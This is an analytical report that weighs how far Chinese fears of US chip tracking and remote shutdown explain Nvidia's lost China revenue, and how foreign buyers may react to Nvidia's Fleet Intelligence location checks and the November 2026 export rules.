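On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress, who was then running the company, did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). In late 2026 Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports of the H200, one of these chips.

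Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a less powerful model that US rules allow. Nvidia told partners that it might deliver only 5–10% of the quantities requested because it could not make enough. The price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year on the unofficial market, where buyers have the least assurance about what they are getting.

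Companies that seriously expected Washington to switch off their chips would probably not pay these prices. For large Chinese technology companies, the trust cost therefore appears to be small, and most of the loss came from restrictions on what they could buy. Some smaller customers may be more cautious. Chinascope quotes an executive at a medical AI company that stepped up its tests of domestic chips after the H20 controversy. The RTX Pro 5500 orders are weak evidence of the government's view, since a company can place an order without knowing whether Beijing will let the goods in.

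### From the bill to the missing orders

Reports document most of the following events in the H20 case, but fewer of the connections between them: American lawmakers proposed tracking, China opened a security inquiry, Chinese officials told companies not to buy, and the orders disappeared.

| Step | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| US bill to summons, May–July 2025 | The CAC cited US lawmakers' tracking proposals | That it meant the Chip Security Act, and would not have acted without it |
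| Summons to guidance against the H20, July–August 2025 | Bloomberg Government's anonymous sources described the notices | That the summons led to the notices |
| Guidance to missing H20 orders, August–November 2025 | Nvidia said that large orders never materialised | That the guidance was the main reason |
| Instruction to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | The *Financial Times* reported the instruction and the halt in testing | That fear of tracking was behind it |
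| Limits on the H200, 2026 | AsiaOne reported the limits and a concern about dependence | Any connection with the backdoor allegations |

The first step is the best documented, because the CAC itself mentioned the lawmakers. China Daily, a state newspaper, went further and reported that the regulator was "concerned" by their proposal. Chen adds that people close to the CAC described the meeting as a warning about the risk that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. If they were right, the warning did not depend much on whether the H20 already had a backdoor.

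The CAC summoned Nvidia 12 weeks after Cotton introduced his bill on 9 May. Washington was blocking H20 sales to China for most of that time, so Chinese regulators had little reason to act sooner. This makes it hard to tell from the timing whether the bill was only a convenient argument once sales had resumed.

The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* instead attributes the summons to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released about a week earlier, which recommended exploring location verification. The plan may have influenced the timing, but Chinese suspicions predated it. On 21 July, two days before its release, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips. Geopolitechs also describes growing scepticism about the H20 after US officials publicly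 called it a fourth-generation chip and suggested that selling it would hold back Huawei.

The H20 case is poor evidence of how a government would react to a working location check, because no US law required one in the H20 and Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act when the CAC summoned Nvidia. The regulator was reacting at least partly to a proposal. A bill can therefore contribute to a loss of market access before anyone builds the feature, and possibly even if Congress later rejects it. A more limited design might not have helped much, because the CAC brought up remote shutdown even though the Chip Security Act did not require it.

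Beijing did not always make tracking its main complaint. In July 2026, after reports that Congress might add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The embassy's remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) did not mention backdoors, but the embassy was responding to all three bills, two of which would restrict sales directly.

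## How much of Nvidia's lost China revenue tracking fears explain

Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 59% between the first and second quarters of its 2026 financial year, which ran from January 2025 to January 2026. Total China revenue has since regained most of that loss, but sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres have not. Chinese fear of tracking or remote shutdown is one of several possible causes.

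The attributable loss is the part of the fall in Nvidia's China revenue that would not have happened without a chip governance feature or a proposal for one. It can arise only while the United States allows the sale, because when Washington refuses a licence, Nvidia loses the sale regardless of Chinese distrust of the chip.

### China revenue by quarter

The 2026 figures come from Nvidia's (2026) quarterly reports to the US securities regulator, which also give figures for the same quarters of 2025. The two quarters to January 2026 share one figure because it is the annual total in edgar.tools' *Segment Information* minus the total for the first half of the year.

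| Quarter ending | China revenue, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $9.66 billion | 22% | H20 on sale until the US licence rule in April |
| 27 July 2025 | $3.99 billion | 9% | Washington blocks the H20 until mid-July |
| 26 October 2025 and 25 January 2026, together | $6.03 billion | 5% | Washington licenses the H20; Beijing discourages purchases |
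| 26 April 2026 | $4.55 billion | 6% | Washington licenses the H200; no sales yet |
| 26 July 2026 | $7.88 billion | 8% | A few H200s delivered |

The rise to $7.88 billion does not reflect a recovery in AI chip sales. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, even if the chips end up elsewhere, so sales to a Chinese server maker filling a European order would count as China revenue. The total also includes gaming and workstation GPUs that need no licence. Shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, such as the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. That is under $900 million, or at most about 11% of the China total.

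H20 sales are a better measure of what Nvidia lost. The company told investors in May 2025 that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April and that the new licence rule had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Demand that quarter was therefore about $7.1 billion, although Chinese companies may have been stockpiling.

In April 2025 Nvidia also warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and it eventually recorded $4.5 billion. The charge covered chips and components it could no longer use, so adding it to the lost sales would count some of the same chips twice.

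Nvidia's outlook of 17 November 2026 puts total revenue for the quarter to January 2027 at $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia made the same assumption in February and May. The forecast is cautious, and Nvidia did deliver some H200s to China in the quarter after the May outlook. But while the forecast is zero, a new tracking rule cannot reduce it.

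### Competing causes and their dates

| Cause | Main dates | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| US licence rules | August 2022 for the A100 and H100; October 2023 for the H800 and others; April 2025 for the H20 | Stopped legal sales of one chip after another |
| US reversals | August 2025, first H20 licences; February 2026, first H200 licences | Reopened a small part of the market |
| Payments to the US government | August 2025, 15% of H20 revenue sought; 2026, 25% tariff on the H200 | Reduced Nvidia's profit on each chip |
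| China's preference for domestic chips | September 2024, August 2025 and November 2025, reported official pressure; July 2026, advice to favour Chinese chips for running models | Reduced purchases of foreign AI chips |
| Better Chinese chips | September 2025, reported official view that they matched what Nvidia could sell | Made it cheaper for Beijing to refuse Nvidia |
| Fear of tracking or shutdown | 9 May 2025, Senate bill; 31 July 2025, summons | Disputed |

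The payments are the easiest to rule out as a reason for buyers to stay away. H200s bound for China must first pass through the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to the 25% import tariff. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so the tariff made the sales less attractive to Nvidia but did not make the chips more expensive for ByteDance or Tencent.

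China's preference for domestic chips is harder to separate from the security complaint, partly because Beijing has several ways to act on it. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had orders to use only Chinese AI chips. Nvidia also describes a Chinese action plan that sets standards for a chip's computing performance per watt and memory bandwidth. Officials could use those standards to keep out an Nvidia chip without mentioning security.

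Most of the systems Nvidia ships are Blackwells, which US rules barred it from selling to China in every quarter in the revenue table. Because this restriction, the biggest one, applied throughout, it does not appear as a fall in revenue. Compared with free trade, the missed Blackwell sales may well be Nvidia's largest loss in China, and a Chinese reaction to tracking did not contribute to it.

### The fall began before the bill

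Nvidia recorded the $4.5 billion H20 charge in a quarter that ended 12 days before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. In the next quarter, its China revenue fell by $5.7 billion. The loss of H20 sales, which had been $4.6 billion the quarter before, accounts for about four-fifths of that drop if all of those sales had gone to Chinese customers. The US government refused to allow H20 sales for most of the quarter in which revenue fell, and China summoned Nvidia four days after that quarter ended.

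The idea of location checks was not new in May 2025. American researchers had been publishing proposals for them since at least 2024, and Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s after those proposals came out, so the proposals are very unlikely to have caused the sudden drop in the spring.

This explains the first fall in revenue but not the failure to recover. Washington began granting H20 licences in August 2025. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased. Nvidia earned only about $50 million under the licences by the end of that quarter, according to Game Industry Library (2025), or about 2.5% of the low end of that range. Nvidia says the Chinese government restricted these sales. If tracking fears cost Nvidia a large amount of revenue,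 those losses began in this period.

### Chips with no mandated feature suffered too

No US law required a location check or a kill switch in any chip that China restricted, so an existing requirement cannot explain Nvidia's lost revenue there. Chinese officials could still have feared a hidden feature or one introduced later.

Tracking fears also do little to explain the 2023 restriction on Micron's memory chips or the 2025 instruction to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. These cases make it plausible that the H20 would have met resistance even without a tracking proposal.

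Nvidia's gaming and workstation GPUs, by contrast, continued to sell in China. Either tracking fears or a policy of protecting Huawei could explain this difference. The Chip Security Act is aimed at data-centre chips, and data centres are also where Beijing most wants to build up Chinese suppliers.

### AMD lost sales as well

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, had a reduced-performance chip for China, the MI308. The April 2025 licence rule covered that chip too, and AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million. Both companies therefore lost sales to the same rule before the tracking bill existed.

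AMD and Nvidia fared somewhat differently after Washington reopened the market. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20s by late October. These figures cover different periods, and $390 million is much less than the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025. Still, AMD seems to have done better than Nvidia relative to its size.

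The Chip Security Act would also apply to AMD's data-centre chips. If Chinese officials mainly feared what the law might require, they had as much reason to refuse the MI308 as the H20. AMD's sales are therefore some evidence against the bill itself as the cause of Nvidia's lost revenue. They fit a fear specific to Nvidia, since the internet regulator summoned only Nvidia and accused only its chips. They fit equally well with a policy of holding back the market leader, whose software Chinese developers already use and which Huawei most needs to displace. The reported order on state-funded data centres, however, covered all foreign AI chips.

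### Chinese buyers kept seeking Nvidia chips

Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects and equipment agreements worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 processors (Baptista, 2026, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*). The buyers included universities, regional computing centres, ventures backed by local governments and large technology companies.

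The $3.2 billion covers chips, buildings and power systems at both planned and finished sites, so it does not measure lost Nvidia sales. One centre in Gansu province expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

Other evidence points to continuing demand. Baptista cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia accounted for 34% of Chinese AI-accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. Huang had said in 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, but he was talking about the company's own ability to sell in China, and chips can also get there through other companies. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwells in Chinese AI models.

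The local-government projects are the most informative part of the Reuters review. In August 2025 Chinese authorities had warned against using the H20, most firmly for government work. Public bodies were still planning computing centres around Nvidia's chips, which is odd if officials were convinced that Washington could switch the chips off. But local governments do not always follow Beijing's wishes, and may care more about attracting an AI industry.

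None of this demand was for a chip with a compulsory location check. Someone who obtains an H100 through a smuggler has an obvious reason to avoid a chip that reports its location, and might buy more untracked chips before a mandate takes effect. The Reuters review is good evidence that suspicion of tracking alone did not deter buyers, but we can't infer from it how they would respond to a working feature.

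### The case that the fears mattered

By September 2024 Beijing already wanted companies to buy domestic chips, yet Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, so industrial policy alone had not stopped the sales. Washington was granting licences again by August, but the orders did not return. Something had changed between April and August, and the Chinese regulator publicly cited tracking as one reason.

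The tracking proposals could also have made the existing policy more effective by giving officials a security complaint to raise. A company that ignores advice to support Chinese suppliers may hope that officials will overlook it. Buying a chip after the internet regulator has called it a possible security risk is more dangerous, particularly for a state-owned company.

Nvidia told investors in its August 2026 filing that draft US bills had already affected its business. After lawmakers proposed mandatory chip features, it said, China's government publicly questioned the H20, "discouraging customers from purchasing our products". Companies face legal liability for misleading investors, so the statement deserves some weight. But Nvidia put no dollar figure on the effect, and it opposes such mandates.

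The US inspection of H200s could have added to the suspicion in 2026, because every chip stopped in the United States on its way to China, and any Chinese official who already feared tampering could suspect it happened there. But no report connects the inspection with Beijing's limits on imports.

### The case for a pretext

Beijing's approval of some H200s in January 2026 suggests that it did not really believe the allegation. Its later advice to favour Chinese chips for running AI models, while allowing some H200s for training them, also suggests this, because a kill switch would be dangerous in either use. The advice makes better sense if Chinese chips were good enough to run models but not yet to train them.

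The security complaint was only one of several official objections to Nvidia. Chinese authorities also pursued an antitrust case, announced efficiency standards and urged companies to buy Chinese chips. All of this would have remained if Congress had dropped every tracking bill in June 2025, as would the memory of Washington cutting off the H20 without warning.

Industrial policy had failed to stop sales before April 2025, but two changes could explain why official pressure worked in August 2025. Chinese chips had improved by then, and the licence rule had shown companies that they could lose their American supplier overnight.

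The pretext explanation is more convincing for the H200 than for the H20, because reports on the H200 gave dependence as the reason. But even if tracking fears were a pretext, Beijing may have needed a respectable public reason to act. If so, and if the bill provided one months before another would have come along, Nvidia lost those months of sales because of the bill. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what Chinese officials would have done without the bill, and when, rather than whether they were sincere.

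### Lower and upper bounds

At the lower bound, tracking fears explain none of Nvidia's lost China revenue. This would be true if Beijing would have restricted the same chips at the same time for other reasons, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

The upper bound assumes that tracking fears caused every Chinese restriction after the summons. For the H20, it counts lost sales of $5 billion a quarter, the top of Kress's forecast, over the two quarters to January 2026. For the H200, it counts the roughly 180,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had licences for but had not received by August 2026. At $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in earlier CNAS research, those chips would be worth $5.4 billion.

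| Period | Lower bound | Upper bound | Basis of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | $0 | $0 | Washington was blocking the H20 for most of the period |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | $0 | $10 billion | Top of Nvidia's H20 forecast, for two quarters |
| February to August 2026 | $0 | $5.4 billion | H200s licensed for ByteDance and Tencent but not delivered |
| Total revenue | $0 | About $15 billion | |

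If Nvidia had continued to sell $7.1 billion of H20s or similar chips each quarter, it would have made about $35 billion in revenue in the five quarters to July 2026. Even on the most generous assumptions, tracking fears explain only a little over two-fifths of the lost revenue.

Lost profit is smaller than lost revenue. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. Subtracting the 15% that Washington wanted from H20 sales and the 25% tariff on the H200 leaves roughly $9 billion in lost profit. The loss could be higher for H20s that Nvidia had already written off, because losing those sales saved no production costs. It could be much lower overall, because Nvidia was short of supply and could use some of the freed capacity for other customers.

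A loss near the top of the range is unlikely, because tracking fears would also have to explain the H200 limits. It is more plausible that Beijing would have imposed a restriction anyway and the summons brought it forward by about three months. Tracking fears would then have cost Nvidia one quarter of H20 sales, or $2 billion to $5 billion in revenue on Kress's forecast. Even a much smaller effect would matter to a cost estimate. One per cent of the $9 billion in profit is $90 million, which would pay for seven years of the most expensive server network that Transformer described.

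Nvidia's H20 order book for July to September 2025 would narrow the range most, if it recorded the date and customer of each order, delay and cancellation. A sudden drop in orders after 31 July would support the tracking explanation. If orders stayed steady until companies received the official notices, the wording of those notices would matter more, especially whether they also covered AMD and what reason was stated. Monthly MI308 sales would help separate distrust of Nvidia from a general policy against foreign chips.

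The upper bound also depends on who owns the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the H200 loss in the table. If Chinese companies have already paid for them, Beijing's import limits are costing those companies money, not Nvidia. If Nvidia still owns them, the upper bound is too low, although Nvidia may be able to sell many of them elsewhere. A breakdown of Nvidia's China revenue by product and delivery location would help show who owns the chips.

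## How buyers outside China respond to location checks

Most companies outside China choose their own AI chips, so if a location check reduces Nvidia's sales there, the loss will come mainly from customers who distrust the check. There is little direct evidence of such losses so far, because Nvidia announced its first broad tracking requirement for foreign customers only on 30 November 2026. Other restrictions were stopping sales at the time.

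### From suspicion to lost profit

A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur might want to buy 1,000 chips for $30 million and rent them out for four years. Its engineers can measure how fast the chips run and read any software that Nvidia publishes. They can't read all the firmware or examine every circuit, so they have to trust Nvidia about what the chips will do when an American server sends them a message. They might worry that somebody will shut the chips down, that records of their workload will reach a competitor or a foreign government, or that a later update will turn the location check into something stronger.

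The company can put a rough price on each worry. If someone disabled the chips after two years, the company would lose about half their value, or $15 million. If it puts the chance of that at 2%, the expected loss is $300,000, which a 1% discount would offset. These numbers are invented, but any buyer that takes the risk seriously has to make a similar calculation.

The political cost of a location check includes only the risk that the check adds, because foreign customers already face the risk of a US cutoff. Suppose the neocloud thinks it has a 5% chance of losing the use of its chips to a US decision, and the check raises this to 6%. The check then adds $150,000 to its expected loss, out of a total of $900,000. The check could also lower the risk, because a company that can prove its chips never moved is less likely to be blacklisted by mistake.

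Whether Nvidia has to lower its price for a worried buyer depends on the buyer's alternatives. If the next-best chips would earn the neocloud $3 million less over four years, it will object to the check but still pay full price. It has even less bargaining power during a shortage, when another customer is waiting for the same chips. Distrust may therefore cost Nvidia little while demand exceeds supply, but reduce its revenue years later, when rivals have better products.

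| Buyer's response | What the chipmaker loses | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the chips | The profit on the order, unless someone else buys them at the same price | A cancelled order or a lost tender |
| Delays | Little, unless the price falls in the meantime or the buyer changes its mind | A later delivery date |
| Demands a discount | Part of the profit on every chip | Usually nothing, because prices are confidential |
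| Gives part of the order to a second supplier | That part, and perhaps later orders once the buyer's engineers know the rival's software | Higher sales at the rival |

Cancelled orders are the easiest response to notice, but other responses may cost Nvidia more. A buyer that spends a year adapting its software to a rival's chips has less reason to come back, even if Nvidia later removes the location check.

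Distrust can also start with the neocloud's customers. A bank that rents computing power may not want anyone outside the data centre to know when its systems are busy. If the bank takes its business elsewhere, even a neocloud that trusts Nvidia will need fewer chips.

Some buyers would refuse a location check for practical reasons. CSIS points out that some data centres are deliberately kept offline, so a chip there could not respond to an outside server. The largest cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that does not respond may be in storage, and its owner may not want to have to prove that to an American official.

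### Pricing what a feature may become

Someone who buys AI chips in December 2026 may still be running them in 2030, so the buyer has to guess what US law will require by then. Representative Bill Foster, for example, plans a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

Under Foster's plan, a chip would stop working if its owner could not get a licence. This goes much further than a location check, but both features rely on a secure key in the chip and on signed messages that the owner cannot forge. A company that has built a location check has therefore done part of the work for a licence check.

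The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 pointed in this direction. According to CSIS, it began with location verification. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have studied additional mechanisms, such as tamper protection or ways to slow a chip down, and could have made them compulsory within two years. The June 2026 text is milder, but buyers who compare the two versions will also see how much a bill can change in 13 months.

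A cautious buyer can add the expected loss from this possibility to the purchase price. If the neocloud in Kuala Lumpur thinks there is a 10% chance that Congress will adopt something like Foster's plan for chips the company already owns, and a 5% chance that Washington would then refuse it a licence, the combined chance is 0.5%. With $15 million at stake, the expected loss is $75,000, or 0.25% of the purchase price, which a commercial buyer would hardly notice.

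A defence ministry could do the same calculation and get a very different answer. If losing the chips at a bad moment would do $1 billion of damage, the same 0.5% chance is an expected loss of $5 million, or a sixth of the purchase price. The ministry might refuse to buy. Fear of later extensions should therefore matter most to a small group of government and infrastructure customers, and an average discount across all buyers would describe its effect poorly.

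The fear also depends on whether a new requirement could apply to chips already in use. A firmware update could add a licence check to them, and an owner who declined the update would also miss later bug fixes. A stronger off-switch that requires new circuits could not be added to those chips. Buyers who expect such a switch have a reason to order before the new hardware comes out, which would raise Nvidia's sales for a while before lowering them.

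Nvidia can't remove the risk with a promise, because its contracts don't bind Congress. A law forbidding remote shutdown would be more convincing than the June text, which only declines to require it. Such a law wouldn't satisfy everyone, since a later Congress could repeal it, but it would cost almost nothing and would address buyers' most serious worry.

### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

The closest thing to a field test is Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that Nvidia plans to impose on neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), the customer installs a small program on its servers that reads data about the chips, without changing anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.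 The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the newer two support its cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

The program's code is public, which partly answers the complaint that buyers cannot inspect what they are installing. Customers can confirm that the program only reads data, but the code doesn't show them the chip's firmware or what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia.

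The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is one known recipient of the location data. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, so neoclouds will have the software in addition to these visits.

Nvidia introduced the requirement in stages. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia already had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November extended the tool to all non-US neoclouds. Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, as cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American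 technology’*. Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether the requirement covers chips already in use or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses.

By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That is evidence that some customers will accept monitoring, particularly when it is free and helps them spot failing hardware. But some of the owners may be American, and others may have signed up for partner status. The number is also small next to Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $3 billion, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 alone.

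Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, gave the most detailed reaction from the trade. The Illinois company sells Nvidia systems and has set up a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin told Martin that if the tool helped customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". He directed his criticism of the new compliance regime at the US government's rules, which he called "another hurdle" and feared could end up "vilifying an entire region".

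Rudometkin is a seller, and he spoke on the day of the announcement, before customers had to do anything. His answer still shows what the tool is worth to a business like his. He wanted licence approval in return for tracking, not a lower price, and he did not object to tracking in principle. If tracked chips wait as long for a licence as untracked ones, customers gain nothing from accepting tracking.

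No report in the first days after the announcement mentioned an order cancelled because of Fleet Intelligence. This is weak evidence that buyers don't mind, since the requirement has not taken effect and large orders take months to negotiate. Even if no one cancels in 2027, that would not prove buyers don't mind, because neoclouds that dislike the tool may have no better alternative while Nvidia's chips are scarce.

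We might learn more from AMD's sales. Nvidia's requirement does not apply to AMD's customers, so a neocloud that objects to Nvidia's monitoring can avoid it by buying from AMD until rules under the Chip Security Act take effect. If foreign neoclouds moved orders to AMD in 2027 and American cloud companies did not, distrust of Fleet Intelligence would be a likely reason. Because buyers can switch to AMD, Nvidia may lose more customers by acting alone than it would under a law that also binds its main American rival.

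### Restrictions that stopped sales in November 2026

A simple comparison of Nvidia's foreign sales before and after 30 November will probably show a drop, but it can't separate the effect of the tracking tool from that of two other restrictions. Both began earlier that month and affect many of the same customers.

Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* based its report on five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business". That complaint is about losing Chinese tenants, and a neocloud could share it without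 objecting to telling Nvidia where its chips are.

The US government imposed the other, the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two relevant licence requirements.

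One licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a score of roughly 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster in two.

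Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

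Sales stopped within days. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites *Financial Times* sources who said that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told customers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. An executive at one cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Some bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million to Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, and ByteDance might abandon the deal.

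Location checks did not cause these large losses. The reports appeared four days before Nvidia extended Fleet Intelligence to all foreign neoclouds, and the people quoted blamed the new export rule. Aolani ran into trouble because of its Chinese customer, and would have done so even if all its chips had been where it said they were.

The restrictions overlap less than they appear to, so their effects can be separated. The table assumes that each data centre uses more than 760 H100s or their equivalent.

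| Buyer | Licence because of the country | Licence because of Chinese tenants | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud that rents mostly to ByteDance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese tenants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norwegian neocloud with no Chinese tenants | No | No | Yes |
| American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese tenants | No, if it qualifies for the exemption | No | No |

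The Norwegian neocloud is the most informative of the four. Neither the remote access rule nor Nvidia's limit on Chinese business should affect its orders, so if orders fall after the tracking requirement begins, distrust would be the most likely reason. Analysts who looked only at Malaysia, where news coverage has concentrated, would mostly be measuring the effect of the licence rule.

The revenue Nvidia books through its Singapore subsidiary is much too high to use as a measure of what Southeast Asian customters might stop buying. It reached $104 billion in 2025, but TechSpot notes that the subsidiary also records some sales for Taiwan and China.

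### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

European buyers have the least to gain from a location check. The country licences introduced in November do not apply to Europe's main economies, so a check cannot open a closed market there. It can only reduce sales or leave them unchanged, unless customers value the monitoring itself.

The available evidence of European distrust is about American technology in general. CSIS draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or decided against buying. The reasons included American control through the aircraft's software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so the example does not show how much software control alone mattered. An air force also depends on its supplier for decades, while a neocloud can replace its chips after a few years.

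CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as a political liability. These companies could market themselves as neutral even if their products were no better. But CSIS does not name a chip that a European data centre could buy instead of Nvidia's. Without an alternative, distrust may lead to more public money for European chip designers long before American chipmakers lose orders.

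European customers can reasonably ask who can see the data Fleet Intelligence collects. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, Seyfferth (2026) told German readers of the website Dr. Web which data the service collects and what tenants should clarify, in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*. Dr. Web also reported that day that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was having US diplomats defend the CLOUD Act, a law that lets American authorities demand data from American providers even if it is stored abroad. Someone who objects to that law has a similar reason to object to a monitoring service run by an American company, especially one meant to help with US government audits.

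None of this evidence measures the size of the loss. A survey of European data-centre operators would help if it asked about a specific feature and a specific discount, because people who keep buying Nvidia chips will still say they are worried if asked generally about dependence on America. Public tenders would be better evidence. A government tender that barred bidders from sending operating data to foreign suppliers would rule out Fleet Intelligence as it now works, even if the bidders trusted Nvidia.

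Malaysia's trade minister said on 12 November that the country was considering a law to let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia was under renewed scrutiny over whether companies there were helping others evade US restrictions. Its plan suggests that a government can dislike American pressure and still accept chip tracking. Who does the tracking may matter more. A Malaysian neocloud might rather report to its own government than to Nvidia, though it might have to report to both.

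On 10 July, BIS (2026) announced that it would ease export controls for the United Arab Emirates, with no reported link to verification. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its support for American security interests. The changes go well beyond chips and include lifting restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes. Because Washington also relaxes controls to reward its friends, a rise in chip sales to the Gulf over the next few years would not by itself be evidence that location checks had improved access.

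### The case that verification raises sales

Supporters of the Chip Security Act think that location checks would increase chip sales, not reduce them as critics expect. In June 2026 six companies, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill. They argued that better verification would assure chipmakers and customers that they were complying with US restrictions, and that this confidence would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

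The companies specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, so a legal mandate would create customers for them. GeoComply, for example, already helps the BBC and the betting company FanDuel confirm where their users are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, opposes the bill and says that rushing it risks "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Both sides have money at stake and neither gives sales figures to support its prediction, so the argument for higher sales should be judged on its logic.

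A reliable location check would give honest foreign buyers a way to stand out. Chipmakers often can't tell them from smugglers' shell companies, and a mistake can be very expensive. In March the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. When governments and exporters can't tell buyers apart, they are tempted to turn them all away, as in the November freeze. Rudometkin has customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks but now face a new layer of compliance because of what other companies in the region might do.

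Location checks could also speed up export licences. A BIS official who approves a shipment to Malaysia today has little idea where the chips will be in a year. If the chips reported their location regularly, approval would be less risky, and the official could approve a larger order or ask fewer questions. Banks might respond similarly, since a lender whose collateral is a warehouse of GPUs would presumably want to know that the GPUs are still there.

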